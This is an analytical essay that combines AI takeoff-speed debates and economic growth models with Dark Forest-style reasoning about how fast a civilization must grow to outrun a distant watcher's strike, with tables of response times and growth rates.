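Hanson asks readers to imagine they are investors considering a company called UberTool, which says it has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is far enough ahead to dominate most industries. Hanson thinks investors would want very good reasons before believing this, and he sees no better reasons for believing a similar claim about a self-improving AI.

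The nearest real example Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed an audience its first computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because a good tool takes "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so he expects improvements in it to come from even more people. He also expects rivals to copy much of what any one team discovers.

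Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because the tools got better but the people designing them had the same brains as before. An AI that redesigns itself improves the designer. Yudkowsky expects such a process to either stall or explode, because only a narrow range of returns would produce growth that looks steady to humans. He also points out that humans have far more power than chimpanzees even though the two species' brains are built in much the same way. Hanson attributes that gap to culture, because language let humans accumulate knowledge that other apes lose when they die.

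Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and Yudkowsky at more than 10%. The language models developed since then look more like Hanson's picture, because they improved through much more computing power and many small changes. However, humans did most of that work, so this progress is weak evidence about what happens once AI does the work.

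Hanson's argument is mainly about who gets ahead, but he accepts that machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow much faster. His argument would reassure a company worried about a rival's secret breakthrough, but not a distant civilization, which has no reason to care whether one company or ten thousand produced the growth.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

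This is slow only by comparison. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano therefore expects enormous economic change, but he claims that growth will pass through 19% on its way to 100%, so the world will already be very strange when the most powerful systems arrive.

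He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be nearly as useful. He therefore expects someone to build the worse version first, and expects it to already have a large effect. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a major exception. The jump from chimpanzees to humans seems to be another, but he points out that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science. AI developers do try to make every system useful, so he expects the last system before human-level AI to be much more useful than a chimpanzee.

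AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reaches a similar view from the record of other technologies. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. Large jumps are extremely rare by this measure, and AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely to produce one, though it treats the question as open. Christiano isn't certain either, and put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

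Growth can be gradual and still leave very little time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model of gradual takeoff in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. AI well beyond human ability follows within another year.

### Ideas get harder to find

Economists who study innovation have found that each advance tends to take more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

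growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity here means the growth that each researcher produces. If it falls, growth stays constant only if the number of researchers rises.

Computer chips are the best-known example from Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, growing around 35% a year. But each doubling eventually required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, because research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. By the time Bloom and colleagues wrote, the original number of researchers would have needed about 36 years to achieve the next doubling.

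"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports falling research productivity in crop yields, medicine and the American economy as a whole. It estimates that American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. On this view, modern growth has been steady only because societies kept adding researchers, which they can't do forever if the researchers are human.

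The exact figures depend on which companies are counted. The blog Nintil questions the chip data for grouping together companies that do very different things, including some that may never have helped to make transistors smaller. Different choices would change the factor of 18, but only a very large change would make research productivity constant.

Proponents of a fast takeoff reply that AI could supply the extra researchers. The returns parameter, r, that Eth and Davidson use already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so treating that difficulty as a further reason for slow growth would count it twice.

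The chip figures support their case. Research effort had to grow by roughly 6.8% a year to keep chip density growing by 35% a year, and dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5. At those rates, each doubling of density took only about 15% more research than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have sped up.

In the American economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort grew by 4.3% a year, while productivity, meaning output for given amounts of labour and capital, grew by roughly 2%. That gives an r of about a half, well below the threshold for acceleration. A civilization might therefore have explosive progress in software and much slower progress in the other technologies that an interstellar weapon needs. The comparison is rough, though, because an economy of robots could also add researchers by building more machines, without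 first becoming more efficient.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments need chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, extra thinking may soon stop helping.

Suppose a project takes a month of thinking followed by a month of experiments. Ten times as many researchers, sharing the work perfectly, cut the thinking to about three days. The project now takes 1.1 months instead of two, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even a million times as many researchers could not quite double the original speed, because the experiments would still take a month.

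Thinking and computing are complementary inputs here, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Economists often describe such cases with the formula

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of research, K is computing power and L is labour, meaning the amount of thinking. All three start at 1. ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power, and in the two-month project it is −1. If ρ is below zero and K stays at 1, the pace cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), no matter how much labour there is. This ceiling disappears when ρ reaches zero.

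| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that an explosion in software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research:

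- Studies of manufacturing typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by many thousands.
- The studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that a company would progress six times as fast if its typical researchers were as good as its best.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
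- Organizations can learn to use abundant labour well, and AI researchers thinking very fast might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited computing power would hardly matter at first but could stop an explosion later. Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training rises 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

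The point about experiments needing less compute is the most interesting, because it challenges the assumption that an essential input is fixed. A sceptic can answer that small experiments don't reveal what works in the largest models, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments at that scale because developers also use them to make the largest models more capable. Forethought responds that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell, yet algorithms kept improving.

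Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the matter in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies respond by buying far more computing power per researcher, that suggests the two are good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough to avoid a ceiling, and if it is zero, labour can't replace computing power at all.

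The simplest version of the model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would leave an explosion possible. Replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models lowered the estimate to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is near zero, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

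Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Computing power can also hold back the loop without imposing a ceiling. Suppose ρ is zero, but computing power carries two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. Doubling the labour then raises research effort by about 26%, and the software loop accelerates only if r is above 3. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses this weighting and finds returns below that threshold. It proposes randomly varying researchers' computing budgets to see how much smaller budgets slow their work. This would probably teach us more than another analysis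 of 27 data points.

Training data could also be a limit, since past progress used exponentially more of it. Forethought answers that a software explosion would not need ever more data, because it counts learning the same abilities from less data as a software improvement. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how far such improvements can go.

Even advocates of the software loop are fairly restrained about its size. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give it about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

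### Slow adoption

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, would have no immediate impact on the world. They think even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and expect its effects to take decades. After a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use the products, and organizations have to change how they work.

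For this reason, factories took a long time to benefit from electricity. Many owners first replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came decades later, after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. AI faces similar delays wherever a mistake can do serious harm or the law requires human approval, as in hospitals and courts.

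The obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion needs only one kind of organization to adopt AI quickly. An AI company that automates its own research understands the technology, has strong reasons to use it and needs few outside permissions. It wouldn't need to spend years retraining AI workers, because it could copy a skilled one. Slow adoption elsewhere could limit the company's income and access to new chips, but it wouldn't directly stop the software loop.

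Weapons fall somewhere in between. Governments can adopt technology very quickly when they feel threatened. The Manhattan Project, for example, produced a working atomic bomb in about three years. A civilization would have to wait for AI to spread through mines, power stations and factories if attacking another star required vast new industry, but not if a small self-copying probe were enough.

The adoption argument matters a great deal for forecasts of the next ten years on Earth, but much less for Liu's premise. Even if a technology takes fifty years to spread, that delay is negligible on the timescale of the universe.

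### Can a civilization keep growing?

Limited resources could also stop growth, even if research never does. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) starts from the usual reason for expecting visible aliens, which is that a civilization whose colonies kept founding new colonies could fill the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, far less than the galaxy's age. Nobody has seen such a civilization, so perhaps none exists.

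Haqq-Misra and Baum object that this assumes growth continues at an exponential or faster rate. Earth has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so humanity can't keep increasing its use of Earth's resources exponentially. A society that tries must eventually slow down or collapse, and the same may be true of other civilizations. Those that slowed down might not have reached us yet, and those that collapsed might have left nothing we have noticed. The galaxy could therefore contain many civilizations without looking crowded, even if none of them are hiding from hunters.

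A limit on exponential growth is possible but has not been established. The authors accept that the limit may lie beyond a single planet, so that a civilization could grow exponentially until it had settled its whole solar system. They also accept that sustained exponential growth may be possible even if no civilization has managed it across a galaxy.

The argument does little to rule out a single short leap. Humanity's energy use could double about 13 times before it needed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and ten doublings would be enough for an asteroid-sized strike on another planet. A civilization could therefore become dangerous to another star system while using less energy than its own planet receives as sunlight. Even if it collapsed a century later, a weapon it had already launched would keep going.

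Collapse would still make dangerous neighbours rarer at any given moment. If most civilizations that leap ahead destroy themselves soon after, a cautious observer who finds a young one may only have to stay hidden until the danger passes. Civilizations that slow down in time to avoid collapse are less reassuring. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that they could remain technologically capable, and even settle other planets, while expanding too slowly to fill the galaxy. Such a civilization could keep improving its weapons without much growth in energy use or territory, the changes a distant observer could most easily see.

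## How fast growth must be to outrun a response across light-years

Suppose a civilization begins its leap today, and a stronger one d light-years away has decided to leave it alone unless that happens. The light that shows the leap beginning takes d years to arrive. If the stronger civilization fires at once, with a weapon that travels at a fraction b of light speed, the weapon needs another d/b years. The response time is therefore

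R = d + d/b years.

The stronger civilization can safely wait and see only if the leap takes more than R years. If the leap is faster, the weaker civilization reaches the threat threshold before the strike lands.

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away. A watcher there with a light-speed weapon has a response time of 8.4 years, so a leap on Earth would have to take less than 8.4 years to outrun the strike. Over longer distances, slower leaps are enough. Luo Ji's 300-year leap outruns a light-speed strike from anywhere beyond 150 light-years, and a strike at a tenth of light speed from anywhere beyond about 27. At a hundredth of light speed, the limit is about 3 light-years, and since no other star is that close to the Sun, the leap would outrun a strike from any of them.

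| Distance | R at light speed | R at 0.2 of light speed | R at 0.1 | R at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | 25 years | 46 years | 424 years |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 60 years | 110 years | 1,010 years |
| 50 light-years | 100 years | 300 years | 550 years | 5,050 years |
| 150 light-years | 300 years | 900 years | 1,650 years | 15,150 years |

The weapon that destroys Luo Ji's star in the novel moves at almost light speed. Breakthrough Starshot is a proposal to use lasers to push gram-sized probes to nearby stars at a fifth of light speed. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) uses it as a test case. For a light-speed weapon, R equals the communication cycle against which *Dark Forest Theory* measures a leap. Slower weapons make R longer, so a leap can be slower than the essay's definition allows and still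 succeed.

The formula gives the shortest possible response time. Watchers also have to notice the leap, agree on what it means and prepare a weapon, and each year spent on these steps adds a year to R. If the first century of a 300-year leap looks like ordinary growth, the watcher has only 200 years left, and the leap outruns a light-speed strike from more than 100 light-years away, rather than 150. A watcher could save time by stationing probes near its neighbours in advance, but it would have to know where to put them.

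Missing the deadline also isn't necessarily fatal, because a civilization that has just crossed the threshold still has to fire, and its weapon needs time to arrive. If it fires a weapon at a tenth of light speed from 50 light-years away, the weapon takes 500 years to arrive, and light from the launch arrives 450 years earlier. The target could use those centuries to prepare defences, move people elsewhere or strike back. A light-speed weapon gives no such warning, because it arrives at the same time as the light from its launch.

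### Growth rates and distances

The table below gives the distances beyond which two sizes of leap outrun a light-speed strike. The smaller is a thousandfold rise, or ten doublings, which by the rough calculation given earlier would let humanity's industry throw something with the energy of the dinosaur-killing asteroid at another planet. The larger is 44 doublings, from humanity's present power use, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, to the Sun's entire output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts.

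| Growth | Thousandfold rise | Outruns a strike from beyond | Rise to the Sun's output | Outruns a strike from beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 350 years | 175 light-years | 1,550 years | 775 light-years |
| 30% a year | 26 years | 13 light-years | 117 years | 58 light-years |
| Doubling every year | 10 years | 5 light-years | 44 years | 22 light-years |
| Hyperbolic, first doubling in 35 years | Just under 70 years | 35 light-years | Just under 70 years | 35 light-years |
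| The same, but no doubling faster than a year | 73 years | 36 light-years | 107 years | 53 light-years |

Humanity's energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year over the past half-century. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* assumes a slower rate of 1%, at which energy use would take about 3,000 years to reach the Sun's output. At these rates, many potential watchers could see the growth begin and still act in time. Tens of thousands of stars lie within 175 light-years of the Sun, but only a few dozen lie within 13 light-years, and only the three stars of the Alpha Centauri system, including Proxima, lie within 5.

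Another way to use these numbers is to ask how early a watcher would have to fire. If a neighbour's capability doubles every D years, it will double R/D times between the moment the watcher sees and the moment a strike lands. The watcher therefore has to fire when the neighbour still appears to be R/D doublings short of the threshold. At 50 light-years with a light-speed weapon, R is 100 years:

- At 2% a year, the neighbour gains about three doublings, so the watcher can hold its fire until the neighbour appears to have about a seventh of the lethal capability.
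- At 30% a year, it gains about 38 doublings, and the watcher has to fire when the neighbour appears to have less than a hundred-billionth.
- If capability doubles every year, it gains 100 doublings, a factor of about 10³⁰, so a civilization with no technology worth mentioning would already be too close.

Arithmetic can only roughly test Luo Ji's claim that even an infant civilization is dangerous. At this distance, the claim holds for a neighbour that doubles every year but not for one that grows at 2% a year.

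If civilizations are rare, even very slow growth could outrun a response, and no explosion in the ordinary sense would be needed. Westby and Conselice's estimate of around 36 communicating civilizations in the Milky Way would probably put the nearest one thousands of light-years away. At 5,000 light-years, even a light-speed strike has a response time of 10,000 years. A civilization could complete all 44 doublings in that time by growing at 0.3% a year, a pace that people would call stagnation.

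### The hyperbolic case

For the hyperbolic rows, the first doubling takes 35 years, as it does at 2% a year, so the whole series lasts just under 70 years. The thousandfold rise and the rise to the Sun's output would finish within a month of each other. No industry could grow that fast, because moving material between planets takes months. In the last row, the doubling time therefore never falls below one year. This limit hardly changes the time needed for a thousandfold rise, but it adds nearly four decades to the time needed to reach the Sun's output.

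Hyperbolic growth gives a watcher little useful warning, because most of the time passes while growth still looks ordinary. In the version with the one-year minimum, the first three doublings take 61 years and raise capability only eightfold. Capability then reaches a thousand times its starting level in less than 12 years. A watcher who realizes what is happening on seeing the third doubling can respond in time only from Alpha Centauri, even with a light-speed weapon.

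Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe a physical process that would behave similarly. Machines would mine Mercury and turn the material into solar collectors around the Sun to power more mining. If each cycle takes five years, they calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass going in the last four. The mining would finish before a light-speed strike could arrive from more than about 16 light-years away, even if the watcher recognized the first mine for what it was. A watcher who noticed only the final four years would have to be within two light-years to strike in time, and no other star is that close.

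Their timetable is optimistic. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports an objection from the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, who calculated with the astronomer Phil Plait that recovering the energy spent on taking Mercury apart would take 174 years. That figure depends on how many collectors are running. The energy that holds Mercury together is about 2 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in under an hour and a half, so taking 174 years to recover it implies collectors that catch only about a millionth of the Sun's light. The objection is serious for the early stages, when collectors are few, and much weaker later. Even a project that took the full 174 years would finish before a light-speed strike could arrive from more than 87 light-years away.

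### Energy as a measure of danger

"Redshifted civilizations" uses raw power as the main measure of what a civilization can do, whatever technologies it has. This measure is useful because energy sets a hard limit on how much mass anyone can throw and how fast. It also lets astronomers compare civilizations without guessing at their inventions.

Power use, though, can overstate or understate how dangerous a civilization is. A civilization might use its star's whole output and still not know how to aim anything at a planet 50 light-years away. Or it might have a lethal weapon that needs very little power at launch, such as a self-copying probe or the broadcast that dooms Trisolaris. Power figures also miss improvements in efficiency. A modern computer chip, for example, does vastly more calculation per joule than one from 1970.

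The distances for the 44-doubling leap are therefore best read as an upper limit for a civilization whose knowledge keeps pace with its industry. If the threshold is much lower than the Sun's output, the leap is shorter, and even much closer watchers can't respond in time. If knowledge lags behind industry, the leap lasts as long as it takes to invent the weapon, and watchers can learn little about when to worry from growth in energy use.

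### Reaching the threshold and overtaking

Luo Ji says a weak civilization that leaps ahead becomes stronger than its neighbour. His argument would hold with less growth, because a civilization could do its neighbour serious harm long before catching up.

Suppose the strong civilization is G doublings ahead. The weak one doubles its capability every Dw years and the strong one every Ds years, so each year the weak one gains 1/Dw doublings and the strong one 1/Ds. The gap closes in

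G ÷ (1/Dw − 1/Ds) years,

provided the weak one is growing faster. If they grow at the same rate, the gap never closes, and if the strong one grows faster, it widens.

Suppose a strong civilization starts 20 doublings, or about a millionfold, ahead of a weak one, but doubles every 20 years while the weak one doubles every 10. The weak civilization catches up after 400 years, when it has doubled 40 times and the strong one 20 times. But if it needs only ten doublings to become dangerous, it crosses that threshold after 100 years. If the strong civilization is 100 light-years away and has a light-speed weapon, its response time is 200 years. It can watch and wait and still stop the weak civilization from overtaking it, but not from becoming dangerous.

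This assumes the threshold is fixed. But a growing civilization may improve its defences or spread to other planets, and either would raise the capability needed to harm it seriously. If the threshold stayed ten doublings below the strong civilization's capability, the weak one would need 200 years to reach it. If the two grew at the same rate, it would never get there. The danger from a weak neighbour then depends on whether it grows faster than the strong one.

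AI makes this more likely to matter. If AI can make technology grow explosively, a much older civilization has presumably had its own explosion. It may still be growing quickly, in which case a newcomer with the same kind of AI has no obvious way to catch up. Or it may have reached technological maturity, meaning it has nearly every capability that physics allows, so its capability barely grows. In the example above, a newcomer would then close the gap in 200 years, but it would face the same physical limits, so it could equal the older civilization but not overtake it. That may be frightening enough if both can destroy planets, but Luo Ji makes the stronger claim that the newcomer could overtake the older civilization.

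### Takeoffs of one year and ten years

Whether a takeoff lasts one year or ten makes almost no practical difference to a watcher more than five light-years away. Light from its start would take more than five years to reach the watcher, and a light-speed strike would take more than five years to come back, so even a ten-year takeoff would be over before the strike landed. The two would be very different to live through, though, and AI forecasters argue at length about which is more likely.

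Alpha Centauri is the only other star system close enough for it to matter whether a takeoff lasts one year or ten. A watcher at Proxima could land a light-speed strike 8.4 years after a takeoff began, in time to interrupt a ten-year takeoff but not a one-year takeoff. To arrive within the ten years, a weapon would have to travel at more than about 72% of light speed.

A takeoff ends with very capable AI, which still has to produce a weapon that can cross interstellar space. Suppose industry must then double ten times, once a year, to build one. The whole process takes 11 years with the fast takeoff and 20 years with the slow one, so it finishes before a light-speed strike could arrive from more than 5.5 or 10 light-years away, respectively. If the industrial stage takes a century instead, these distances become about 50 and 55 light-years, and the length of the takeoff makes little difference.

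Slower growth would therefore help a distant watcher only if it made the leap much longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, which fits 300 years of progress into ten, would shrink the distance for Luo Ji's leap from 150 light-years to 5. If slow adoption and experiments stretched the same progress to 50 years, the distance would still be only 25 light-years. To reassure watchers 100 light-years away, a sceptic has to argue that the leap will take at least two centuries, much longer than the delays most critics of a fast takeoff have in mind.

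For AI developers on Earth, the distance d is practically zero, so the response time is only the time they need to notice what a rival has done and act on it. That may take months or years, so a ten-year takeoff could leave them time to respond, but a one-year takeoff would not.

### Slow fleets and the wait calculation

In the overtaking formula, the slow fleet that Universe Today describes is a rival whose capability never doubles, so it loses a lead of G doublings after G × Dw years. If humanity's capability doubled every 35 years, it would grow nearly 3,000-fold during the Trisolaran fleet's 400-year voyage. If it doubled every ten years, it would grow about a trillionfold. The fleet would arrive as the weaker side if its lead at launch were smaller than humanity's growth during the voyage.

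Kennedy (2013) says the same about colonists, whose technological level "will remain static" once they leave and whose supplies run down on the way. This is slightly too strong, because light-speed messages can still reach a ship moving at under 1% of light speed, as readers commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) point out. The home planet could send a fleet new designs throughout the voyage. The fleet could build only what its tools and materials allowed, but its software might stay nearly up to date, which would help a great deal if the most important improvements were in AI.

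Technological growth also makes it hard to decide when to leave, because a later, faster ship may overtake an earlier one. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) postulates that whenever someone launches an interstellar probe, a later probe will arrive sooner and with better equipment. If that were always true, there would never be a good time to launch.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, shows that under steady growth there is a best time. Suppose the trip would take τ years with today's fastest ship, and the speed of ships doubles every h years. A ship that leaves after t years arrives

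t + τ/2^(t/h)

years from now. Waiting shortens the trip a lot at first and then less and less, so at some point another year of waiting saves less than a year of travel. Someone who leaves at exactly that point arrives before anyone who leaves earlier or later. For Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result: with growth of 1.4% a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145. Heller restates the model and puts the earliest arrival 712 years after 2006, somewhat sooner than those two figures add up to.

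Heller also thinks 1.4% is much too low. Between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe, top speeds grew about 4.7% a year, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, waiting for a faster ship stops being worthwhile once the trip takes less than h/ln 2, or about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, this happens when ships reach about a fifth of light speed.

The wait calculation can shorten the response time of a civilization with slow weapons. Suppose a watcher at Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light-years away, sees a leap begin on Earth and has a weapon that would take 100 years to get here. If the watcher fires at once, the weapon lands about 104 years after the leap began. If its weapons double in speed every 15 years, it does better to wait 33 years and fire one that takes only 22, which lands about 59 years after the leap began. A leap of 80 years would outrun the first weapon but not the second.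 A watcher whose weapons are improving is therefore more dangerous than the formula for R suggests, at least when the leap takes many decades. Waiting makes no difference against a ten-year leap, because both weapons would arrive too late.

An attacker worried about its lead might wait even longer. Suppose both civilizations double their capability every ten years. A fleet that leaves at once and travels for a century loses ten doublings of its lead on the way, while one that leaves after 33 years and travels for 22 loses only about two. Waiting longer than 33 years would reduce the loss further but delay the fleet's arrival. The best launch date therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to arrive before its neighbour crosses the threshold or with the largest possible advantage.

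These results depend on the assumption that speed grows steadily, and Heller does not claim that the trend will continue. Readers of Centauri Dreams object that his trend joins very different kinds of vehicle into one curve, that horses were much faster than the locomotive it starts from, and that probes leaving Earth have hardly become faster since the 1960s. They also object that a Starshot probe could not stop at its destination. That would be a problem for a colony ship, but a weapon does more damage if it doesn't slow down.

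Kennedy's assumption fits especially badly with Liu's premise. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he argues that a discovery in one field is unlikely to make growth depart suddenly from its overall rate, and that voyagers would be wrong to delay in the hope that one will. An attacker who believes in technological explosions can't rely on this, because its own next leap might make any fleet it launches today obsolete. But it also has a reason to hurry, since its neighbour might leap first. It can't calculate when to launch without an estimate of how likely each leap is.

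### Watchers close to light speed

Liu compares civilizations whose clocks run at about the same rate, which is a good approximation even for very fast ships. At a fifth of light speed, time on board runs only 2% slow, and at nine tenths of light speed, a year on board corresponds to about 2.3 years outside.

For the vessels in "Redshifted civilizations", the factor is 10,000. Observers on a vessel heading roughly towards Earth would see the history of human civilization, from the end of hunting and gathering to the Voyager probes, in less than a year.

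The response time d + d/b does not change, because the light and the weapon still cross the same distance at the same speeds in the galaxy's frame. But if the crew spends a week deciding what to do, nearly two centuries pass outside, and those years add to R. This is presumably why the paper suggests that such a civilization would want autonomous systems to deal with threats as they emerge.

Observers on a vessel moving away from Earth would see events there in extreme slow motion, because the light from each later event has farther to travel to reach them. They would learn most of what had happened only when the vessel slowed down, and by then a civilization they remembered as primitive might have had thousands of years to advance.

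These vessels are also unusually easy to destroy because they move so fast. A 100-kilogram object floating in a vessel's path would hit it with about 10²³ joules, comparable to the energy of the dinosaur-killing impact. An attacker would need only enough energy to put the object there, so the threat threshold is far lower than for a planet. Humanity has already sent heavier objects out of the Solar System while controlling far less than the power of a star.

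An attacker has to predict the vessel's path in advance, because light from the vessel barely outruns the vessel itself. The crew could try to make the path unpredictable, but at an acceleration humans can tolerate, the vessel could move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year of galactic time. A civilization that lived on such vessels would have better reasons than most to fear a primitive neighbour, even one growing at only a few per cent a year.

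## What history and current AI measurements show about growth rates

If technology grew only as fast as humanity's energy use, about 2% a year, many watchers could see a leap begin and still interrupt it. The fear of a nearby primitive civilization therefore depends on growth becoming much faster. Economic history has some precedents, and AI may be producing another.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the past two million years as a few long periods of exponential growth, called modes, each much faster than the last. A new mode starts as a small part of the economy, grows at its own rate, and eventually makes up most of the total. A 2000 revision fits this idea to 54 estimates of world output in two ways. The first adds up four exponential curves, and the second blends three using the kind of formula that economists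 apply to labour and computing power.

| Mode | Doubling time, curves added | Doubling time, curves blended |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Hanson prefers the blended version, which accounts for the gradual change from farming to industry without adding an unnamed growth mode. In this version, the economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 150 times as fast under industry as under farming. A similar jump from industry would make the economy double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the transition first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Even an observer at Proxima Centauri who saw the transition begin could not strike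 Earth within those six years.

Hanson's forecast became more cautious as he revised the paper. In the May 2000 version, he concludes that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but the passage quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* has "could see". In the final abstract, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode.

The weaker wording is easier to defend. The curves fit past data with an average error under 2%. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the version with added curves predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. Predicting the next mode is much harder, because the prediction rests on only three earlier speed-ups, one of which is the change from growth in animal brains to growth in human numbers. Hanson also concedes, in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, that the data on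 the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

Growth since he wrote is some evidence against the version he prefers. In that version, the industrial mode catches up with the old one in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between their two rates, or about 5.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year.

### Roodman's hyperbolic curve

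David Roodman, a researcher at the funder then called Open Philanthropy, asked whether one accelerating curve could replace the separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the equation

growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is world output and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. From estimates of output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman puts B at 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long.

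Real history has plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman adds random shocks to his model. Each shock can delay or hasten everything that comes after it, as an early epidemic might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years. He then simulates thousands of alternative histories, starting from output in 2019. In the median history, output becomes infinite in 2047, and different choices of data move that date to between 2041 and 2060. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in the model the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

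He doesn't believe the literal result. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plainer account of the work, he calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, but reports that it handles the last two centuries badly. When he fits it only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while actual output since 1990 is low compared with them. If the model were right, the errors would be scattered at random.

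The gap has widened since 2019. On a curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output in 2026 should be about two thirds higher than in 2019, but seven years of growth at 3% raise it by only 23%.

Earlier curves of this kind also gave unreliable dates. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Hanson's own hyperbolic fit reached infinity in 2004. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) used both population and economic data and got 2052, give or take ten years.

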